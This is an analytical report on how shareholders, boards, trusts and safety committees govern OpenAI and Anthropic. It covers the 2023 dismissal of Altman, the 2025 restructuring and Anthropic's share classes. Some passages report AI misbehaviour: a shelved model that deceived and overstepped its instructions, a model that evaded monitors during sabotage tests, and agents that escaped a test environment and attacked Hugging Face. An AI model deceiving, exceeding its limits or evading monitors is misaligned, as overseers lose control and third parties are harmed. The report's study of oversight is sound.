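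Another obstacle is that even large shareholders have few votes. BlackRock, for example, has only 2.5% of the votes at Alphabet. Several large funds could act together, but that carries legal risks. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce output. Funds that asked every AI company to slow down at once could face a similar accusation.

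Delaware law gives diversified owners little help either. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider the harm its business did to its shareholders' other investments. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh harm to outsiders, so a diversified fund might have a better legal argument there than at Meta. The fund would still have to convince a judge that no sensible person could have made the directors' decision.

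## What does OpenAI's history show about boards, investors and staff?

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting the company's investors, who had no vote on who sat on the board. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving. OpenAI has since restructured, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California made it put the board's safety powers in writing.

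### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, chose its own members and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. The subsidiary warned investors in its operating agreement that the mission came before profit and that they would be wise to think of their investment as a kind of donation. Microsoft had promised about $13 billion and supplied computing power but had no board seat.

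Three of the board's six members worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the best-known AI researchers in the world. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, a software engineer who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had worked in robotics. No member represented an investor. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023 and the board had not replaced them, so four votes were enough to remove Altman.

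### What the directors said they had not been told

Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman on 17 November. They said in a statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*).

In a podcast interview six months later, Toner said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times.

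In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the other people involved.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't compare the full findings with Toner's account. The summary and her account may conflict less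 than they seem to, because a director could stop trusting a chief executive over what he had told her about safety processes without believing that any particular product was dangerous.

The directors complained that they couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them about the company. More technical expertise would not have solved that problem. Sutskever, who was on the board, already understood OpenAI's models about as well as anyone.

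### Five days in November

The board named Murati interim chief executive. Brockman quit the same day, and so did three other staff, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft had learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Its first response was mild, saying that it remained committed to Murati and her team, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press.

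Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and Murati was also trying to bring him back. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, and soon offered everyone else at OpenAI a job at matching pay.

More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take up that offer unless the directors resigned. Under a deal reached by the end of 21 November, Altman returned as chief executive, though not at first as a director. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

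### Why the board lost

Microsoft had power over the board because it could hire the whole staff at once and give them the computing power to continue their work. Investors had less legal leverage. They wanted Altman back, and some considered suing, according to a Reuters report cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but a lawsuit would have been slow, and the operating agreement put profit second.

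Another explanation is that the staff forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman by threatening to resign. The operating agreement couldn't stop them from leaving, and the directors would then have controlled a company with valuable models but almost nobody to run or improve them.

The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It's hard to say how many employees signed the letter because of the money. They also admired Altman, feared for their jobs, felt pressure from colleagues and had heard no good reason for the dismissal. But the letter is poor evidence that technical staff, left to themselves, judge a company's safety without regard to money.

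The third explanation is that the directors failed because of their own mistakes. They prepared in secret because, Toner has said, they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. Their silence afterwards is much harder to defend. Even Shear, the chief executive they had just chosen, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article. Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman but then campaigned for his return. WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and that the directors were inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

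The staff's letter threatening to leave probably decided the outcome, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat believable. OpenAI could have survived if Microsoft had hired only Altman and Brockman, and many of the staff would have hesitated if they had had nowhere to go together. The directors' mistakes help explain why almost everyone signed. If the directors had explained in writing why they fired Altman, and had appointed an interim chief executive who agreed with the decision, the staff might have split, though the board might still have had to reverse it.

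Although the board formally controlled the company, the people who could leave held the real authority. AI researchers led both sides, and two of them, Sutskever and Murati, changed sides within days, so the episode is a poor example of financiers overruling technologists.

### The 2025 restructuring

The dismissal and its reversal started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed to end the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, have legal power over charities. After they intervened, OpenAI kept the non-profit in charge of some things. The table draws on the comparison by Not For Private Gain, whose members campaigned against the original plan.

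| | 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the non-profit control? | The whole company | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | The choice of directors, and safety and security decisions |
| What is its financial stake? | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more |
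| Must OpenAI stop competing with a safer project that is close to human-level AI, and help it? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as a published principle, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

The non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, the foundation held 26%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

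These percentages have probably fallen for shareholders who did not buy more. The Paypers reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In September, Not For Private Gain put the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which would be about 23% of the company at the March valuation.

The foundation's power doesn't depend on these percentages, because it owns a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the foundation's written approval to give other shares a vote in those elections, with some exceptions for one existing class.

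Other shareholders did gain a limited power over the board that investors lacked in 2023. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote of the shares, but they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months without the foundation's support. At the October 2025 percentages, owners other than the foundation had 74% of the shares, so about nine-tenths of those shares would have had to vote together to remove a director the foundation wanted to keep. That would have been impossible without Microsoft, and the foundation would have chosen the replacement.

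### The attorneys general's conditions

An ordinary public benefit corporation lets its directors weigh safety against profit. The attorneys general set a stricter rule for OpenAI. Under the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. A director who voted to release a risky model because a delay would hurt the share price would break this rule.

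However, OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security issue. The release of a model with dangerous cyber capabilities clearly counts, but the size of the safety team's budget or a contract to deliver a new model by a certain date might not. An executive who wanted to avoid the rule could try to describe a decision as commercial.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's senior managers to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company to report publicly on its mission every year. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to examine these transactions at the foundation's expense.

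The conditions give the public a representative with legal power, which the public lacks at most AI companies. But the attorneys general are lawyers who oversee thousands of charities, so they can more easily notice a change to OpenAI's charter than a flawed test.

#### Directors with two jobs

In September 2026, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sat on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. They must attend annual training on which duties apply in which role. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that even conscientious people can keep the two roles apart, and argues that the foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors means little if its own directors are loyal to the company first.

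The board's membership has also shifted towards finance since 2023. It now includes Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, and two people who run banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Vélez's and Vince's companies are OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain describes as a possible conflict of interest. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the only two directors who are mainly AI researchers, are also the only two without a vote on the company's board, where they are observers.

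One advantage of that arrangement is that Kolter and Christiano owe nothing to the company's shareholders. But it also means that no AI researcher has a vote when the company's own board decides on budgets, pay and strategy.

The foundation's wealth gives it another reason to favour growth. It will receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company's value would have to rise from about $500 billion to more than $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain argues that this could bias the foundation towards speed when caution would be better for the public. But a 15-year deadline gives the foundation little reason to care about a delay of a few months, and a catastrophe could wipe out its stake.

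### Musk's lawsuit and the plan to list

Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued to undo its turn towards profit. He sought $150 billion, but a jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk said he would appeal. He also owns a competing AI company, so his interests were not simply the public's. Still, the case forced people to testify about how OpenAI's board works, which nobody else had managed to do.

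The verdict removed a large obstacle to selling shares to the public. In June OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for a listing (Fortune, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). It had not chosen a date and said some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (Fox Business, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Not For Private Gain cited reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner, and asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would remain in place afterwards.

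Under the California agreement, new public shareholders could not elect directors unless the foundation allowed it. But the pressures of 2023 could return in another form. If directors stopped an important model, thousands of employees could see their savings lose value the same day. A listing would also reduce the pressure in one way, because employees who can sell shares at any time depend less on a single pending sale.

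### The Safety and Security Committee

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest authority to overrule executives on safety. The Decoder listed four members after OpenAI reorganised the committee in 2024, and Christiano joined in September 2026, so it now has five members if nobody has left.

| Member | Main background | Vote on the company's board? |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Professor of machine learning | No |
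| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Software engineer and chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general who led US Cyber Command | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, formerly at Sony | Yes |

None of the five is a financier, unlike the members of Alphabet's risk committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, and helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. He says he owns no OpenAI shares. He has estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years, and thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Given those views, he is unlikely to approve a release just to be agreeable.

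Christiano's appointment also appears to meet a deadline about seven weeks early. The attorneys general had given the foundation a year to have a second director who was not on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer at the company.

#### What it can learn

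Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must receive everything directors regularly receive, and any additional safety information they get. These rights protect him from knowing less than the directors, but they don't give him information that management hasn't shared with any of them.

Under another clause, which may be more useful, the company must give the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, the foundation's board decides. The committee could probably use this clause to have engineers run a test that the committee designed, or to get full-time staff.

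Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the foundation has hired people to give away money. However expert they are, five part-time directors cannot follow the work of thousands of employees. Without oversight staff, they mostly depend on management to tell them which problems need their attention.

#### What it can stop

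The committee could already delay a release before the restructuring, as OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments. The California agreement specifies that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so management can't defeat an objection by showing that a model passed its tests. It also requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, but the contract's terms are not public.

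Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. In November 2025 Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential (Fortune, 2025). At the Musk trial the following spring, he testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said executives had never pushed back.

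The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, had called the non-profit's control "illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony weakens that claim. But the lack of resistance may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has so far asked only for delays they could easily accept. It would help to know how long the delays lasted and how they affected the business.

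### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is a chance to see whether the committee matters in practice. The company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

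| Question | What OpenAI's rules provide | What is known about this case |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommended it? | The Safety Advisory Group, a staff panel, advises leadership | Researchers raised concerns; it is unclear whether the panel made a formal recommendation |
| Who decided? | The chief executive or someone he chooses | OpenAI confirmed the decision and Jain explained it, but it is unclear who made it |
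| Did the board's committee take part? | It can demand safeguards or halt the release | Unclear |

Altman or his delegate probably made the decision, since the rules give them that job. The committee may have demanded it, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Its silence proves little because it keeps its proceedings confidential. Executives may have acted partly because they expected the committee to object, in which case its power would have mattered even if it never met. OpenAI announced its agreements with embedded outside assessors only in November, too late for the assessors to reveal much about the decision.

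Shelving this model also cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company already had a new flagship to sell. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the news broke. A deceptive model that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, so a chief executive who cared only about revenue might have stopped it too. A better test would be a model that worked well, that customers wanted and that only the safety staff feared.

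The original Astra came closer to that. OpenAI paused some of the work on it in August because of its cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first public case of its kind. Less than a month later, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called the model better behaved than its predecessor but harder to monitor. The model sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to during sabotage tasks. OpenAI did not mention the committee in the overview, so readers could not tell whether Kolter and his colleagues had approved the release or attached conditions.

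The committee may find it hardest to influence decisions made long before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain describes several moments in the preceding weeks when someone could have stopped the tests. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

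The committee's remit covers both the development and release of models, so it could have objected to any of these decisions if it had known about them. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about them before the attack. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the investigation.

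## Does Anthropic's trust keep shareholders out of safety decisions?

Anthropic tried a different way of protecting its mission from investors. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders with no financial interest in the company, and gave them the right to elect a growing part of its board. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq, which allowed members of the public to become shareholders.

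These new owners have almost no say over safety, mostly for reasons other than the trust. The founders kept a majority of the general shareholder vote, and executives make most decisions about models without needing the trustees' consent.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which it described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus.

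| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, the co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has the only share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
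| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust does not choose. Class F and Class T give power over different things, so their votes cannot be added together.

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the stock market, the buyers would gain votes that Amazon never had. They would share 49.9% of the vote with the other Class A holders, so the founders' majority would stay the same.

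### How the founders' vote works

If a shareholder proposed requiring an outside laboratory to test every new model and the founders opposed it, the proposal would fail with 49.9% of the vote even if every Class A share were voted in favour. The founders' actual advantage is larger, because each of them also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic warned buyers they generally could not affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

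The founders need a majority among themselves to use the Class F share, so while all seven remain, four of them can decide a general vote. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal with 60% support among Class A shares would then also get 60% of the Class F votes, and pass.

Public shareholders would decide the result if the vote were deadlocked, but this should be rare because seven people voting yes or no can tie only if somebody abstains. A deadlock becomes more likely if one founder leaves, because the remaining six could split three to three.

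The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. Neither issuing more shares nor giving shares away reduces the founders' 50.1%. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their equity, but could donate 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. If all seven donated 98%, they would together own about 34 million Class A shares, or roughly 0.2% of the company, and still control the general vote.

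If the founders gave away most of their shares, they would gain less from rushing a profitable model to market, which is good for safety. But they would also lose less if a bad decision ruined the company. Their reputations and their own views about AI would matter more to them than the share price, and outsiders have few ways to check either.

### Who elects the directors

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general vote elects three, so the trust and the founders can normally fill every seat together.

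Investors had a seat of their own before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post based on the charter then in force, explains that common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. Under an earlier charter, certain matters had also needed approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board. The listing brought in many more shareholders, but the founders now control the vote for all three seats outside the trust's control, so outside investors can no longer choose a director themselves.

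The trust is meant to have five members, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Shareholders do not vote for them, although the founders helped choose the first group. In an interview in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent.

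The board can also put certain appointments or removals to employees, who vote through their Class E shares. Most employees understand AI better than an ordinary shareholder does, and some work on the tests that a dispute might be about. But they cannot start such a vote, and many own shares whose price could fall if the company held back a model. An employee vote therefore brings people with a financial interest back into the company's governance, though they are the group with the most technical knowledge.

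Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" when one holder can choose most of its directors, and exempts it from some rules on board independence. Anthropic qualifies because its trust, run by independent trustees, has that power. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the committee that deals with nominations and governance. Nasdaq would normally reserve that post for an independent director.

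### The trust's first three years

The trust started with little power. According to Morley and colleagues, it could at first elect one of five directors, and the number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would elect a majority within four years whatever happened.

The trustees were slow to use these rights. They could appoint their first director from the autumn of 2023 but did not until May 2024, when they chose Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. They gained the right to fill a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November, enough for a majority of the five-member board, but they filled neither on time. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in 2025.

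The board had grown to seven by the time the trust had its majority. The appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April 2026 gave the trust four directors, if loops is right that it also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The majority came about 17 months after the trust could first have had one, but within the four years that Anthropic had promised.

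The trust's majority on the board lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May and left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees had still not replaced Kreps by early October, so Amodei had the deciding vote on an evenly divided board for more than four months.

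There is no evidence that the board split this way over a safety decision, and good directors can take a long time to find. But the trust's main power is choosing directors, so an empty seat weakens it much more than it would weaken an ordinary investor. The trustees, not the shareholders, were responsible for filling the seat.

The trust has also had trouble keeping members. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had joined. He left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he did anything improper. But trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and if they can expect jobs there, they have a reason not to annoy its executives.

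Some changes to the trust's terms were cosmetic. In September, for instance, Anthropic turned the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one share with the same power. The founders' new share was far more important. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, the company asked its existing shareholders to approve it before the listing. The trust kept its majority of the board, but the founders would control every shareholder vote except the trust's own.

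### What the trustees know

Anthropic wants its trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. There were four trustees at the time of the October filing.

| Trustee | Background | Closest match to Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; formerly at the charity evaluator GiveWell | Social enterprise |
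| Richard Fontaine | Runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute | National security |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist; chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 | Public policy |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and government science adviser | National security |

None of the four trustees built a career in AI safety, the first field on the company's list. Paul Christiano, one of the original five, did, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

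Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, is the trust's first physicist. He was on one of the teams that discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and was the first project scientist of what is now the Rubin Observatory in Chile. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

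Stubbs's experience as an astrophysicist is useful for judging tests of AI models. Astronomers often have to draw conclusions from faint signals and ask whether a fault in the instrument could explain them. Someone reading a model's test results similarly has to ask whether a low score means that the model is incapable or that the test was bad. Stubbs has also written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI when a model gives different answers to the same question. He has probably spent less time on how a model might hide its abilities during a test, a problem that does not arise in astronomy.

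Bernanke's background could help with more than finance. Anthropic pointed to his leadership of the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. A central banker has experience making urgent decisions with incomplete data and resisting people who want more comfortable ones. He would still need someone else to tell him whether a safety test was sound.

The trustees' choices of directors show the same preference for experienced leaders over AI specialists. None of the four people they had appointed by October was mainly an AI researcher. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan runs a company that has to show regulators that a drug is safe before selling it, which is good preparation for weighing evidence and accepting delay. But the committee has no AI researchers, while OpenAI's equivalent has two. METR's specialists could not fully agree on how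 fast Anthropic's own research was speeding up, so Narasimhan and Liddell need good technical advice from people who do not report to the executives the committee oversees.

### Who decides on a model

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that would send the release of a dangerous model to the board. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make decisions about training and release.

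The next table draws on both the policy and the company's charter. The right to advance notice comes from the version of the charter in force shortly before the listing.

| Decision | Who normally makes it | What the trust can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's risks are acceptable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Learn of it afterwards |
| Whether to go ahead mainly because rivals' models already pose similar dangers | The same executives, with the approval of the board and the trust | Refuse |
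| Daily management and strategy | Executives, supervised by the board | Advise |
| Transfer of a sufficiently capable model, or of most of the company's shares | The company or its shareholders | Receive notice in advance |
| Election of four directors | The trust | Decide |
| Election of three directors | Shareholders, so normally the founders | Nothing |

Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer are both co-founders, so they have two of the four votes needed to control the Class F share. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them, and their colleagues hold most of the other founders' votes. Both understand the technology very well. The weakness is that some of the same people propose to build a model, approve it and control the general vote.

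The trust's strongest power over a particular model is its right to refuse approval when executives justify a decision by comparison with rivals. This authority to stop a model is real but narrow. It comes from Anthropic's safety policy, which the company has rewritten before, and executives have some influence over whether it applies. If they argue that their safeguards are good enough on their own, they do not need the comparison, and the trust learns of the decision afterward.

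Otherwise the trust has to act through directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which it can do indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic denies in its prospectus that the trustees have any authority over daily management or strategy.

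Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that executives plan to release a model on Friday, and the trustees think it is too dangerous. They can first ask Amodei, the chief executive, to wait. If he refuses, they can ask the directors they elected to stop him, which would take four of seven votes. If those directors also refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect others, who can then order a delay or dismiss Amodei.

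Every step is lawful, but the last would be very hard to complete by Friday. The trustees would need to find replacement directors willing to overrule the company's founders in their first week on the board. They would also have to hear about the problem in time, and their right to advance notice covers the transfer of a powerful model, not every release. The threat of removal may still influence directors long before a crisis, but only if they believe the trustees would use their power. Outsiders cannot see that influence.

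The trust might also learn more by bringing in experts. *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post about Anthropic's plan to go public, says that the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. If so, the review could make up for some of what the trustees do not know. A review that arrived after a model's release would be too late to affect that release, though it would help with the next model.

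### Is the trust powerless?

Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, make the best case for it. Directors tend to serve the people who elect them, and the trustees gain nothing when the share price rises. Directors chosen by the trustees can therefore put safety first without fearing that investors will remove them. The trustees must also use their powers to combine profit with the company's mission, so they cannot ignore the business.

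The comparison with OpenAI supports part of this argument. Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board of the company they oversee, and the trust's single share has no claim on profits. The trust is clearly the better design for incentives, but OpenAI's committee looks better informed and better able to act quickly, because it includes AI researchers and has an explicit right to halt a release.

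Critics argued early on that the trust's independence might mean little. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from the website AI Lab Watch, pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. If a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust at will, the trustees would have had to stay on good terms with the people they were supposed to restrain. An update to the post welcomed Kreps's appointment but said it was probably late, which it was.

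The later charter weakens this criticism but doesn't fully answer it. When loops read the charter in October 2026, it contained no way for other shareholders to overrule the trust. They could convert its special share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Any power to abolish the trust without its consent therefore had to come from the separate trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a voting agreement that might limit how the trust chose directors was public, so outsiders had to judge the trust's independence without them.

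Mowshowitz thinks the main threat now comes from inside the company. He concluded from the prospectus that the founders would largely run Anthropic as long as they held the Class F share, and could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. He also thought the trust looked designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds fit that description, although trustees can question a skipped test without being machine learning experts.

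Founders and employees could plausibly form an alliance, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get their way, but Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on some questions, which could settle a dispute without destroying the company. If the trustees removed a popular founder's allies, many staff would probably side with the founder, whether or not he was right about the model. The employee vote therefore protects better against reckless trustees or investors than against a reckless founder.

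The prospectus answered several of the critics' questions:

- The trust has the right to a majority of the board, and its special share has no expiry date.
- Public shareholders cannot win a general vote against the founders, so they cannot use one to overturn what the trust does.
- If somebody outside the trust ever gained control of the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

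The last answer is the weakest. Directors of a public benefit corporation already have wide freedom to decide how to balance competing interests, and a new holder of the Class T share could elect directors with very different ideas about humanity's long-term good. The filing also did little to reassure people who worried about the trustees' expertise or wanted a clear rule that dangerous releases must go to the board.

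The founders' departure would make the trust more important. Once the Class F share was gone, Class A shareholders would decide the general vote for the first time, but the trust would still elect most directors. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, so investors who wanted to change the company would have to wait longer. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then, so its lack of technical expertise could matter more in ten years than it does now.

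### What investors dislike about it

Kahn reported that critics complain the trust and the founders' votes leave public shareholders with little say over the company's direction. Directors also serve staggered terms, whereas most large American companies now elect the whole board every year. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the company must balance their interests against a public mission.

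Some of these concerns are reasonable even for someone who cares only about safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at only about 2%. If he and his co-founders became careless, all the public shareholders together could not outvote them. However, losing the vote probably makes little difference to safety today, because investors in other AI companies have rarely used theirs to ask for better tests or slower releases. Investors also bought huge numbers of Anthropic's shares after reading that their votes would not count.

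Another objection is that trustees who protect a mission may have too much power. Jesse Fried, a law professor, has compared AI companies with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose owner, Unilever, had agreed to let an independent board look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, and several American states reacted by selling almost $1 billion of pension fund investments in Unilever. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the guardians of the mission could do what they liked, however much it cost Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) develops the comparison.

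Anthropic's trustees could create a similar problem, because they choose their own successors and lose nothing if they wreck the company's finances. A way for the founders and employees to overrule them would reduce that danger, but it also makes safety advocates doubt the trust's strength. Anthropic could not fully satisfy both these advocates and people who worry about unchecked trustees, because any power that lets the founders overrule foolish trustees also limits the trust's ability to restrain foolish founders.

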